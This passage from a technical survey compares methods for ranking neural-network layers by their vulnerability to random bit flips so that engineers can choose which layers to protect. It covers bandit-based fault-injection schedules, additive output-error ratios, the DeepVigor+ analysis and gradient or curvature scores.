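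Bubeck, Wang and Viswanathan (2012), in *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure the difficulty of finding the top k arms by each arm's distance from the boundary. For an arm in the top k, this is its lead over the best arm outside. For any other arm, it is how far the arm trails the weakest arm in the top k. The number of plays needed grows with the sum of 1/distance² over all arms, so a few arms near the boundary account for most of the plays.

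Their algorithm, Successive Accepts and Rejects, would work like this for layers:

1. Inject the same number of faults into every undecided layer.
2. Estimate each layer's distance from the boundary.
3. Settle the layer with the largest distance, accepting it if it has the highest failure rate and rejecting it if it has the lowest.
4. Continue with the remaining layers until the top-k set is complete.

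With the 4,200 injections that Bhaduri and colleagues used on 15 groups, this schedule would settle the first group after 99 injections per group. The last two groups would receive 743 each instead of 280. The margin of error on the closest comparison would shrink by a factor of 1.6, which is useful but far from enough to separate blocks 4 and 2.

Accepting arms early matters as much as rejecting them early. In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, an older algorithm that only rejects arms did badly at finding more than one top arm. In ViT-Tiny, the final normalization layer would be a candidate for early acceptance.

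The theoretical guarantee is too loose for planning a campaign. For 15 layers with a 0.36-point gap at the boundary, it requires at least 38 million injections for 99% certainty. The proof assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it does not use the small variance of rare failures.

This algorithm works with a fixed budget. A fixed-confidence method instead sets the acceptable risk of a wrong choice and stops as soon as the evidence meets it (*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, 2016). *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms* (Shahrampour and Tarokh, 2017) lists LUCB among the methods of this kind that find several top arms. In each round, LUCB samples the arm in the current top set with the lowest lower confidence bound and the arm outside it with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the confidence intervals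 of these two arms overlap by less than a chosen tolerance, which prevents endless sampling of two nearly equal layers. The intervals have to be wider than ordinary 95% intervals, because checking the results after every round makes a false difference more likely to appear by chance.

No published study appears to have applied top-k identification to ranking a network's layers by fault injection. Ruospo and colleagues' iterative sampling adapts to the results, but aims for the same margin of error in every layer. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, a large layer with an 11% failure rate needs about 6,600 injections, and one with a 2% rate needs about 1,300. The method therefore uses the most injections on the most fragile layers, even when they clearly belong in the top k.

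The closest related method, *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025), searches for sensitive bits. It first ranks weights by the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves around each weight. It then starts with the top bits of the highest-ranked weights and uses each result to choose the next bit to flip. On a small network for a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider, it found half of the sensitive bits 37.5 times as fast as random flipping, compared with 22.7 times for the Hessian ranking without feedback. On two other networks the speedups were 6.0 and 6.7, compared with 4.2 and 7.0 without feedback. *PrioriFI* does not estimate failure rates, so engineers would have to correct for the order in which it chose bits before using the sensitive ones it found to rank layers.

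## Replacing layer combinations with single-layer measurements

Ranking layers one at a time is enough to choose which set to protect only if the effects of faults in different layers combine predictably. At high fault rates, accuracy losses don't combine predictably. In the made-up three-layer network described earlier, protecting layer A or layer B alone did not improve accuracy, but protecting both restored much of it.

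Huang and colleagues therefore score each layer by how much its faults change the network's numerical outputs. These changes follow a simple addition rule, so N single-layer measurements can replace tests of all C(N,k) sets of k layers.

### The error ratio

To score a layer, they run images through the undamaged network and again with random flips in that layer. Each output number changes by some amount Δ. The error ratio, which they call RRMSE, is

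R = √(average of Δ²) / (standard deviation of the undamaged output).

A ratio of 0.5 means that the typical disturbance is half as large as the normal spread of the output.

The model treats the disturbance as following a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. Each neuron adds up many weighted inputs, so an error that has spread through a layer or two reaches later neurons as a sum of many small errors, which tends towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. Huang and colleagues checked this in LeNet, a small image classifier. They flipped one random bit in the input of the second convolution layer, repeated this many times, and recorded the error of one neuron in that layer and in each of the three after it. The errors fitted a normal curve in the three later layers but not in the second convolution layer, where the error had not yet spread.

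The model also predicts that the ratio barely changes from layer to layer. A layer that sums m weighted inputs multiplies the variance of the normal signal and the variance of the error by the same factor, about m times the variance of the weights, so the ratio of the two stays the same. In VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, at one flip per million bits, the ratio stayed within a small range across layers.

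### From the ratio to accuracy

For a classifier with two classes, the model gives the accuracy directly. Suppose the right class scores d points more than the wrong one, and faults disturb each score with a standard deviation of σ. The gap between the scores then varies around d with a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the network answers wrongly whenever the gap falls below zero. Two scores that lie d apart have a standard deviation of d/2, so R = 2σ/d, and the result is

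accuracy = ½ + ½ × erf(1/R),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. A ratio of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 99.8%, a ratio of 1 gives 92%, and a ratio of 2 gives 76%.

With more classes, more wrong classes can end up scoring higher than the right one, so the same ratio lowers accuracy more. Huang and colleagues tested VGGNet-11 on tasks with 2 to 1,000 classes, and the versions with fewer classes lost accuracy more slowly as faults increased.

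Their formula for many classes matched experiments in which they ran a single image 10,000 times. It fitted less well with 10,000 different images, probably because the winning margin differs from image to image. They therefore fit the S-shaped curve mentioned earlier to a few measured points:

accuracy = 1/c + (A − 1/c) × (1 + e^(−ms)) / (1 + e^(s(R − m))),

where A is the accuracy without faults, c is the number of classes, and m and s come from the fit. Accuracy drops most steeply around R = m, and a larger s makes the drop sharper. (The printed formula has A + 1/c in place of A − 1/c. With no faults it would give A + 2/c, which is 0.2 points too high for 1,000 classes but 20 points too high for ten.) A curve fitted to four points closely followed the measurements at 31 bit error rates, from one flip per 10 million bits to one per 10,000.

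As long as accuracy falls as the ratio rises, the set of protected layers that leaves the smallest ratio also leaves the highest accuracy, whatever the exact shape of this curve.

### Why the largest single ratios win

Suppose faults in layer 1 change an output by Δ₁ and faults in layer 2 change it by Δ₂. If the changes simply add up when both layers are faulty, then

average of (Δ₁ + Δ₂)² = average of Δ₁² + average of Δ₂² + 2 × average of Δ₁Δ₂.

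The faults in the two layers are independent, and the changes they cause average zero, so the products Δ₁Δ₂ also average zero. Dividing by the variance of the undamaged output gives, for L layers,

R² = R₁² + R₂² + … + R_L².

This step does not require normal errors, which matter only for turning the ratio into an accuracy.

Protecting a layer removes its term from the sum. Moving protection from one layer to an unprotected layer with a larger ratio always lowers the remaining sum, so the best k layers to protect are the k with the largest single-layer ratios. The same N measurements are enough to find the best layers to protect for any k.

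If four layers have ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the squares of the ratios add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30, so the total ratio is √0.30, or 0.55. Protecting the two most disruptive layers reduces the sum to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and the total ratio to √0.05, or 0.22. The table compares this with protecting the other pairs. Its accuracies come from an invented curve with a clean accuracy of 70%, 1,000 classes, m = 0.5 and s = 10.

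| Ratios of the protected layers | Remaining ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 61% |
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 35% |

Like the high-rate scores discussed earlier, these ratios already include exposure, so an engineer should not multiply them by the layer's size.

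The rule also applies across bit error rates. Four times as many flips cause four times the squared disturbance, so the ratio grows with the square root of the rate. Every layer's ratio grows by the same factor, and the model therefore predicts the same ranking at every rate. The ratio also keeps rising after accuracy has reached chance, so it can separate layers with tied accuracy scores, such as A and B in the earlier example.

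Even a correct ranking is useless if the fault rate is too high for protecting k layers to help. If the four ratios were ten times as large, protecting the best pair would leave a ratio of 2.2, and accuracy would be about 0.1% whichever pair the engineer protected.

Huang and colleagues tested the addition rule on 8-bit versions of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18. They drew 32 random combinations in which each layer had zero, one or two bit flips per 100,000 bits. The measured ratios agreed well with those they calculated from the layers' separate ratios.

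### Fewer images and fewer flips

The error ratio needs fewer test images than accuracy does to give a stable measurement. Accuracy uses only whether each image's prediction is right or wrong, while the ratio uses a graded result for every output, or 1,000 values per image for a network with 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues repeated the same test on VGGNet-11 with several random seeds, at one flip per million bits, and the ratios became consistent across seeds with far fewer images than the accuracies did. They use 1,000 images per measurement instead of 10,000. An accuracy of around 60% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is often too large to rank layers. The ratio also needs no labelled images, since it compares the network's outputs with and without bit flips.

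*MRFI* (2023) describes a fault-injection tool with built-in measures of error size and gives an example of this sensitivity. The experiment flipped one bit in the first convolution layer of VGGNet-11 and averaged the results over 10,000 images. Flipping a bit in an activation left accuracy at 76.49%, the same as without faults, while flipping one in a weight lowered it to 76.34%, a difference of 15 images. The average size of the error distinguished the two kinds of fault much more clearly, but the number of disturbed neurons was a poor guide to the harm.

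The second saving comes from flipping only the top bit of each integer. Suppose a number can range from −B to B. Flipping its top bit changes it by B, flipping the next bit changes it by B/2, and so on. Averaged over the eight bits of an 8-bit integer, the squared change is

B² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) / 8 ≈ B² × (4/3) / 8 = B²/6.

A random flip therefore has a typical size of B/√6, and a top-bit flip is √6, or about 2.4, times as large. For 16-bit integers the factor is √12, or about 3.5, so one top-bit flip causes as much squared disturbance as 12 random flips. A researcher can inject only top-bit flips and divide the measured ratio by √6 or √12 to estimate the effect of the same number of random flips.

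That conversion is wrong if a researcher keeps the bit error rate unchanged and flips only the top bit. The number of flips then falls by a factor of 8 or 16, but the top bit alone accounts for three quarters of the squared disturbance, so the measured ratio is only 13% too low in both formats. When all layers use the same number format, either correction is the same for every layer and does not change the ranking.

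Flipping fewer bits saves time only if injection is slow. Huang and colleagues note that injecting faults at a low level can interfere with parallel processing. With a tool that flips many bits in one operation, the saving would be small.

Flipping only the top bits of the 8-bit weights can also miss the most sensitive parts of an integer network. Many 8-bit networks store their biases (constants added to each sum) and running totals as 32-bit integers. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that these 32-bit parts were more sensitive than the 8-bit parts at the same fault rate.

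### The test on VGGNet-11

Huang and colleagues used the whole method to choose three of the eight convolution layers in a 16-bit version of VGGNet-11, with bits flipped at a rate of one in 20,000.

| | Testing every set | Single-layer ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 56 sets of three fault-free layers | 8 single faulty layers |
| Images per configuration | about 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Inferences | 560,000 | 8,000 |
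| Bits flipped | any | top bit only |

This is a 70-fold cut in inferences. Measuring eight layers instead of 56 sets gives a factor of seven, and using fewer images gives a factor of ten. The single-layer measurements also need the undamaged outputs for comparison, and one clean pass over the 1,000 images reduces the saving to about 62-fold. Additivity saves far more in deep networks. In the 153-layer example, it alone cuts the number of configurations by a factor of about 4.3 million.

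Huang and colleagues report a 560-fold saving for VGGNet-11, but the 70-fold figure is safer. They do not itemise the extra factor of eight, which presumably comes from injecting fewer errors. In another example, which plots accuracy against the bit error rate, they count a 16-fold saving for flipping only the top bit of 16-bit numbers. The same count here would give a 1,120-fold saving. Dividing 560,000 inferences by 1,000 images also gives 560, so they may have left the eight layers out of the calculation.

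They then ran the full test, and the three chosen layers gave the highest accuracy of all 56 sets. A random choice would have had a 1 in 56 chance of picking the best set, so the ratios contain useful information about the layers.

This was a fairly easy test, however, because VGGNet-11 is a short, plain chain of layers. Huang and colleagues do not give a number for the winning set's lead. If it was much less than a percentage point, sampling error may have affected the result, because an accuracy measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of up to half a point. They could also have used their eight ratios to predict the order of the other 55 sets, which would have tested the model much harder and required no more fault injections.

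### Do errors from different layers really add up?

The addition rule assumes that faults push an output up as much as down. Random bit flips in integers nearly meet this condition. *From Arithmetic to Logic* derives the average change in an integer weight w as −p(1 + 2w), where p is the bit error rate. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and 8-bit weights that average zero, flips at the rate used for VGGNet-11 shift the sum by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of about 33.

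Activation functions can upset this balance. ReLU, a common one that replaces negative numbers with zero, lets large positive errors through in full but cuts off large negative ones. Errors from two layers can then both tend to push later neurons upwards, so the products Δ₁Δ₂ no longer average exactly zero.

Large errors also compound. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) gives the growth of relative rounding error over L layers as (1 + ν)^L − 1, where ν is the error each layer adds. For 20 layers with ν = 0.01, this is 0.22, close to the 0.20 from simply adding the layers' errors. With ν = 0.1, it is 5.7, compared with 2 from addition. If the squared ratios in the four-layer example compounded this way, the total would be 0.57 instead of 0.55.

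This kind of compounding does not change which layers to protect. The total becomes (1 + R₁²)(1 + R₂²)… − 1, and removing the largest ratios still lowers it the most. The top-k argument fails only when particular pairs of layers interact, so that the harm from leaving two layers unprotected depends on the specific pair, not just on each layer's ratio.

No later fault-injection study appears to have searched for such pairs. The closest evidence comes from quantization, where engineers choose which layers can use fewer bits while losing the least accuracy. *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network* (2017) derives essentially the same addition rule, in which the squared effects of noise in separate layers add up to the effect of noise in all of them. *Efficient and Effective Methods for Mixed Precision Neural Network Quantization* (2023) describes two tests of additivity. In the first,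 the researchers cut pairs of layers from 4-bit to 2-bit precision, and the accuracy losses they predicted from single layers correlated with the measured losses at 0.98. In the second, they trained 135 versions of ResNet-50 with random mixtures of precisions, and a linear formula accurately predicted each version's accuracy from the precision of its layers.

A high correlation can still lead to the wrong choice when the best sets of layers have similar losses. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming* (Deng, Sharify and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples in which the aim is to pick the two layers whose quantization increases the network's loss the least.

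| Network and pair of layers | Sum of single-layer costs | Cost with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, layers 12 and 19 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| ResNet-34, layers 22 and 23 | 0.394 | 0.254 |
| ResNet-50, layers 19 and 24 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, layers 19 and 25 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Choosing a pair of layers by adding their single-layer loss increases gives the wrong pair in both networks. The loss then rises 7% more than necessary in ResNet-34 and 15% more in ResNet-50. Layers 22 and 23 of ResNet-34 are the two convolutions of a single residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut that adds the group's input to its output. Their rounding errors partly cancel, so their joint loss increase is about a third smaller than the sum of their separate ones. *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) likewise reports better results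 in MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and the language model BERT after adding interaction terms for pairs of layers.

These examples probably overstate the problem for soft errors. Rounding always changes a given weight in the same way, so the errors in two layers can cancel or reinforce each other every time, whereas random flips differ from run to run. In the approximation that Deng and colleagues use, the interaction between two layers is a sum of products of an error in one layer's weights and an error in the other's. When the errors are independent and average zero, these products also average zero over many runs. Interactions between randomly damaged layers should therefore matter mainly when the errors are too large for the approximation to hold.

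An engineer who doubts the addition rule can measure the interaction between two layers by injecting faults into both at once and subtracting their separate squared ratios from the result. Measuring all 11,628 pairs in the 153-layer network would take 2.7 days at 20 seconds each. Deng and colleagues make the equivalent measurements for quantization, which took about one GPU-hour for ResNet-34. They then choose the layers with an integer quadratic program, an optimization method that can account for both single-layer effects and pair interactions.

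### Depth, shortcuts and clipping

A layer's ratio has to be measured at the network's output, even though the model predicts that the ratio hardly changes along the way. *From Arithmetic to Logic* describes a simple alternative in which every layer multiplies the squared error by a constant factor. Over ten layers, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the squared error to 11% of its original size, while a factor of 1.25 makes it about nine times as large. The squared errors from different layers still add up, and a measurement at the output already includes the shrinking or growth.

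The layers of a real network can differ greatly in sensitivity. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, added random noise at the same setting to one layer at a time in the language model Llama-3 8B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose 12.5-fold for the least sensitive layer and about 175,000-fold for the most sensitive.

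Residual connections alone do not break the addition rule, because a single-layer measurement covers every route an error takes to the output. The rule fitted the 32 mixtures for ResNet-18, which has residual connections. But that test checked only the total ratio, and Huang and colleagues ran the full top-k comparison only on VGGNet-11.

Integer networks clip each activation to a fixed range, so two large errors in the same neuron cannot add up in full, and the measured total falls short of the predicted one. Clipping also makes very fragile layers harder to tell apart, because their ratios stop growing. The remedy is to measure at a lower bit error rate, where few values reach the limit, and scale the ratios up.

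Errors within one layer are often not independent either, because a single particle strike in a graphics processor can corrupt a group of parallel threads. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, flipped register bits during each basic operation of a network, recorded the patterns of wrong values and replayed them in a faster simulator. For the object detector YOLOv3, the simulated effects matched those of direct injection with about 99% accuracy. Such clusters violate the assumption of independent flips behind formulas like the √6 rule. Errors in different layers stay independent as long as they come from separate strikes, so an engineer could inject realistic patterns into one layer at a time and still add the squared ratios.

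The ratio is also an average over images, so it gives a single ranking for all inputs. Two of the same researchers and their colleagues argue in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* that a fixed ranking wastes protection on inputs that tolerate faults well. They train a small network to predict which inputs and layers need protection, which reduced the computational overhead by 42% on average compared with a fixed selection.

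### Floating-point networks

Huang and colleagues tested the addition rule and the choice of layers on 8-bit and 16-bit integers, where the errors are bounded. The normal distribution poorly describes the much larger errors that exponent flips cause.

Mubarik and colleagues compared bit flips with normally distributed noise of the same variance in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In three floating-point formats, the flips were 28 to 40 decibels worse on a standard scale of pixel error, meaning the squared error was roughly 600 to 10,000 times as large. The variance of the error at the damaged layer is therefore a poor predictor of the harm to the output.

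Measuring the ratio at the output would include that extra damage, but averaging squares over many runs can still rank the layers wrongly. Suppose faults in layer P have no effect in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run disturb the output by 1,000 times its normal spread. The average squared disturbance is 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000, so P has a ratio of √1,000, or about 32. Faults in layer Q disturb the output by its normal spread in every run, so Q has a ratio of 1. P ranks far above Q, even though faults in P spoil at most one prediction in 1,000 and faults in Q probably spoil a large share of them.

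Capping each run's disturbance at ten times the normal spread would lower P's ratio to 0.32 and put the two layers in the right order, but the capped ratios would no longer follow the addition rule exactly. Some cap or filter is needed anyway, because the squares of the largest errors are too big for FP32.

A different score may suit floating-point networks better. Most of the failures that Bhaduri and colleagues saw in their vision transformer were total collapses, and nearly all came from one bit position. Let q be the probability that faults in a given layer make the network collapse at a certain bit error rate. If collapses in different layers are independent, the chance that the network survives is

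(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_L).

Protecting a layer removes its factor, so the best k layers to protect are again those with the largest single-layer values, and N measurements are enough. With q values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the network survives 30% of the time without protection and 72% of the time with the two most fragile layers protected. This version would need its own test on a real network, at a bit error rate where most layers usually survive, because sampling cannot distinguish between layers that nearly always collapse.

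## Scoring layers by analysis instead of injection

The error ratio replaces tests of layer combinations with one measurement per layer, but each measurement still requires running the network many times with injected errors. Several teams have tried to avoid most of those runs by calculating how errors spread, or by estimating a layer's vulnerability from its weights and gradients. These scores can take minutes to compute instead of days, but few teams have checked whether they rank the layers correctly.

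### DeepVigor+ step by step

Ahmadilivani and colleagues posted DeepVigor+ in October 2024 and revised it a year later. It estimates the failure rate of each convolution layer in an FP32 image classifier, counting a fault as a failure if it changes the predicted class. Because thousands of different flips change a neuron's output by about the same amount, the method finds how large a change the network tolerates, then counts the flips that cause a larger one.

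1. List the possible errors. If a flip changes one of a neuron's inputs by ε, and the weight on that input is w, the neuron's output changes by δ = ε × w. The program flips the same bit in all the inputs at once, subtracts the original values and multiplies the differences by the weights. Doing this for each of the 32 bit positions gives every possible error without running the network.
2. Sort the errors by size into bins whose edges are powers of two, from 2^−10 to 2^10, with separate bins for negative errors. Smaller errors count as harmless and larger ones as harmful.
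3. Find the tipping points. The program adds 1 to the neuron's output and runs the rest of the network on 100 test images. If the prediction for an image changes, the program tries smaller powers of two, and otherwise larger ones, until it finds the smallest error that changes the prediction. It then does the same for negative errors.
4. Calculate the share of the neuron's possible errors that lie beyond the tipping points. This is the neuron's failure rate, and the average over neurons is the layer's.

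Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 0.2. Flipping the input's top exponent bit adds about 3.4 × 10^37 to the neuron's output, while none of the other 31 flips changes the output by more than 0.3. If the prediction changes once the output has risen by 8, one flip in 32 is harmful, a rate of 3.1%. If a rise of 0.25 is enough to change the prediction, two flips are harmful and the rate doubles.

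A damaged weight affects a whole output channel, because the filter uses the same weight at every position in the image. DeepVigor+ approximates this effect by adding a single value to the entire channel, so analysing weight faults takes very little compute. The ImageNet version of ResNet-18 has 4,800 channels, and a complete analysis of its weights took 23,450 runs, about five per channel. Flipping every weight bit would take 357 million runs. The savings are much smaller for activations, because every neuron needs its own search. Analysing the same network's activations took 20.7 million runs, compared with 70 million for flipping every bit.

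To reduce computation further, the program can analyse a random 10% of the channels in each layer. In each of those channels, it analyses only log₂(n) neurons, where n is the number of neurons in the channel. In a layer with 64 channels of 1,024 neurons, this means analysing 10 neurons in each of 7 channels, or 70 neurons out of 65,536.

One shortcut in the search can miss vulnerable neurons. After adding 1 to a neuron's output, the program calculates how strongly the class scores respond to further changes. If they do not respond at all, it skips the search, on the assumption that no positive error up to 1,024 can change the prediction. The shortcut applied to up to 26% of neurons. But if a neuron with an output of −5 feeds a ReLU, adding 1 gives −4, which the ReLU still turns into zero, so the class scores do not respond. An error of 20 would give 15, which the ReLU would pass on unchanged.

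### Results on six networks

Ahmadilivani and colleagues checked the complete version of DeepVigor+ against the exhaustive weight injections mentioned earlier, which covered 15% of the channels in six networks. The mean error was between 0.82 and 0.98 percentage points. The sampled version needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than the sampling scheme with prior guesses, which needs the fewest runs of the schemes that Ruospo and colleagues published in 2023.

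| Network and images | Mean error (points) | Runs, sampling with prior guesses | Runs, sampled DeepVigor+ | Minutes on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 138,107 | 5,634 | 8.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 218,664 | 11,759 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.93 | 346,070 | 17,702 | 12.7 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 712,264 | 26,441 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.98 | 356,772 | 23,858 | 19.4 |
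| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.88 | 653,867 | 43,005 | 46 |

The error figures cover only weights, so the activation results were not checked against injection. Ahmadilivani and colleagues compared the sampled version only with the complete version, over 50 repetitions. Sampling changed a layer's rate by about 0.05 points or less on average, although the largest error, for activations in MobileNetV2, was 1.25 points. Most of the method's error therefore comes from its approximations, so analysing more channels would not remove it.

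They trace the inaccuracy to two approximations: rounding each error to a power of two and treating every very large error as harmful. The second raises the estimates. For instance, a ReLU turns a huge negative error into zero, and the network may well still classify the image correctly.

The savings look smaller compared with newer sampling methods. Ruospo and colleagues' iterative method needed 41,891 injections to estimate one rate per layer for the weights of a MobileNetV2. DeepVigor+ needed 4,364 runs for its version of the network, which is about 10 times fewer, compared with 59 times fewer than the scheme with prior guesses. For activations, DeepVigor+ needed 9 to 21 times fewer runs than that scheme. Bires and colleagues' TreeFI, which also injects real faults, cut activation injections by a factor of 45 on average on other networks. DeepVigor+ therefore probably has a clear advantage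 only for weights.

Its predecessor, DeepVigor, analyses only activations and needs 1.8 to 4.3 times as many runs for a complete analysis. Ahmadilivani and colleagues report that DeepVigor's error is below 0.1 points, so it may be the better choice for an engineer who wants to compare the activations of similar layers.

### Whether it can rank layers

Many layers' soft-error rates differ by far less than one percentage point. MobileNetV2's exact stuck-at rates, given earlier, correspond to soft-error rates of 2.72% for the first layer and 2.54% for the last. This 0.18-point gap is about a fifth of DeepVigor+'s mean error for that type of network.

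The method could still rank layers well despite a mean error near one point. If it overestimates every layer by the same amount, the order stays the same. Random errors in individual channels also partly cancel when averaged over a layer. But Ahmadilivani and colleagues do not report how closely their layer ranking matches the one from injection, or how far their estimates for whole layers differ from injection results. They still use the estimates to identify layers 1 to 6, 8 and 13 of ResNet-18 as needing stronger protection.

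Mean error is a weak test, as a constant guess shows. Flips in the top exponent bit cause most failures in FP32 weights, so an engineer could skip the analysis and assume that every layer fails at a rate of 1/32, or 3.1%. The overall soft-error rates in the two networks with complete campaigns were about 2.3% and 2.2%, so this guess would be off by 0.8 and 0.9 points at the network level. Its average error per channel would be at least that large.

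A lower guess could have a smaller error. If the true channel rates were spread evenly between 0 and 3.1%, guessing 1.6% for every channel would give a mean error of 0.78 points, lower than DeepVigor+'s error on any of the six networks. Guessing the same rate for every channel would not identify the fragile ones, though. Comparing the guess with DeepVigor+ directly would require the exact rate of each tested channel, which Ahmadilivani and colleagues do not list.

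Running DeepVigor+ on ResNet-20 would be a much better test, because the complete campaign by Ruospo and colleagues already gives the exact rate for each of the network's 20 layers. The analysis would probably take minutes.

DeepVigor+'s layer rates are also rates per fault, so they leave out exposure.

### Scores from gradients and curvature

Gradients give much cheaper scores. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight and h is the curvature, changing the weight by Δw changes the loss by about

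g × Δw + ½ × h × Δw².

One backward pass through the network gives g for every weight. Curvature takes more computation, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight.

Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, avoid building the whole Hessian. They extract its largest eigenvalues λ and the matching eigenvectors v, which mark the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Each weight's score is its entry in the sum

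Σ λᵢ (vᵢ · θ) vᵢ,

where θ is the list of all weights. For comparing whole layers, their tool also estimates the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures of all the weights in a layer.

To test the weight scores, Weng and colleagues flipped every weight bit, one at a time, in four small networks with weights of 5 to 8 bits. Three of the networks compress data from a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, and the fourth classifies CIFAR-10 images. The scores rank weights but not the bits within a weight, so they put all the top bits first, then all the second bits, and so on. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the resulting rankings and the exact results. In the "bit order alone" columns, bits in the same position stay in the order the network stores their weights.

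| Network | All bits: bit order alone | All bits: gradient | All bits: Hessian | Top bits: bit order alone | Top bits: gradient | Top bits: Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, small | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Detector, medium | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Detector, large | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

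Across all bits, the Hessian raised the correlation by at most 0.04 over bit order alone. Among the top bits, it helped a lot on the detector networks but hardly at all on the CIFAR-10 network. Storage order lists the weights of early layers first, so on the CIFAR-10 network, assuming that early layers are more fragile seems to work about as well as measuring the curvature. These correlations are for individual bits, and a layer ranking could agree better or worse.

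These scores suit networks with so few bits per weight because a flip can change a weight only by a limited amount, at most 2 in the medium detector network. A flip can change an FP32 weight far more. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of soft errors during training, flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0) from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), which for the top bit is the factor of 2^128 described earlier.

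The loss formula is accurate only for small changes. With a gradient of one millionth and a flip that adds 6.8 × 10^37, its first term predicts that the loss will rise by about 7 × 10^31. Nearly every weight would get an enormous score, although accuracy cannot fall below chance. The ranking would depend on differences in gradient that stop mattering at much smaller errors. A weight with a gradient of zero would look safe, even if a large error could switch on a ReLU and ruin the prediction.

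Multiplying each weight by its gradient avoids some of the problem because it accounts for the weight's size. The product estimates how the loss would change if the weight became zero, which is still very different from a jump to 10^37. Schmedding and colleagues use a related score from network pruning, the Taylor criterion, to find the weights most worth protecting. *SANAI* (2026), which proposes a defence against deliberate bit-flip attacks, ranks the layers of language models by the sum of these products in each layer. For random flips, it uses the size of the weights instead.

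Curvature has some connection with vulnerability. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) reports that taking curvature into account during training made networks 6.8% more resilient to single-bit corruptions. This modest gain does not show that curvature can rank layers by vulnerability.

### A test against exact layer rankings

In *SAFER*, Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023) directly tested how well ten such scores rank layers. Most of the scores came from attribution, the study of which parts of an input determine a network's answer. They trained small networks of four designs, with two to six layers or blocks each, on the toy task of sorting points from two interlocking half-moons.

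To find the true ranking, they disturbed one layer at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. They set some values to zero, added random noise to all of them, or added a large amount to a few, which most resembles bit flips. The table shows the percentage of networks for which each score put all the layers in exactly the right order.

| Score | Plain, large errors in a few weights | Residual, same errors | Residual with random skipping, same errors | Transformer, same errors | Average over all 15 tests |
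|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 32 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| Gradient | 60 | 30 | 21 | 0 | 43 |
| Weight × gradient | 60 | 32 | 17 | 0 | 43 |
| GradCAM++ | 33 | 72 | 47 | 7 | 43 |
| VarGrad | 43 | 47 | 29 | 14 | 31 |

GradCAM++ combines several powers of the gradient, and VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies when a little random noise is added to the weights. "Random skipping" means leaving out random blocks during training. The ten scores' averages ranged from 31% to 43%. On transformers, no score produced more than 22% correct rankings in any test, and six of the ten never exceeded 1%.

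A random ordering of n layers has a 1/n! chance of being correct, which averages 14% over networks with two to six layers. Most scores clearly beat this on the plain networks. The chance is lower for designs whose blocks each contain several layers, because more layers can be ordered in more ways.

Because the test requires a perfect order, a ranking that swaps two robust layers fails completely, even if the most fragile layer is in the right place. The percentages therefore probably understate how useful the scores are for choosing the top-k layers to protect, which Yvinec and colleagues did not measure.

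The method used to combine weight scores into a layer score also mattered. Using the highest score in the layer gave 39.8% correct rankings on average, compared with 37.1% for the mean and 36.1% for the sum of absolute values, which favours wide layers.

They then applied the scores to ResNet-50 with random bit flips in its weights and activations. They ran the highest-ranked layers twice to detect errors and gradually left more layers unchecked. The plain gradient, which had tied for first on the toy networks, did worst of the scores they tried, while weight × gradient and GradCAM++ did well. With a good ranking, checking 17 of the 52 layers kept the accuracy loss within 1%.

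Yvinec and colleagues attribute the gradient's poor result to the size of the errors, because gradients measure only the effect of small changes. The toy disturbances were never larger than the biggest weight in the layer, so they could not reveal this weakness. The toy results are therefore only limited evidence of how well the scores work for FP32 bit flips.

### Learning from a few injections

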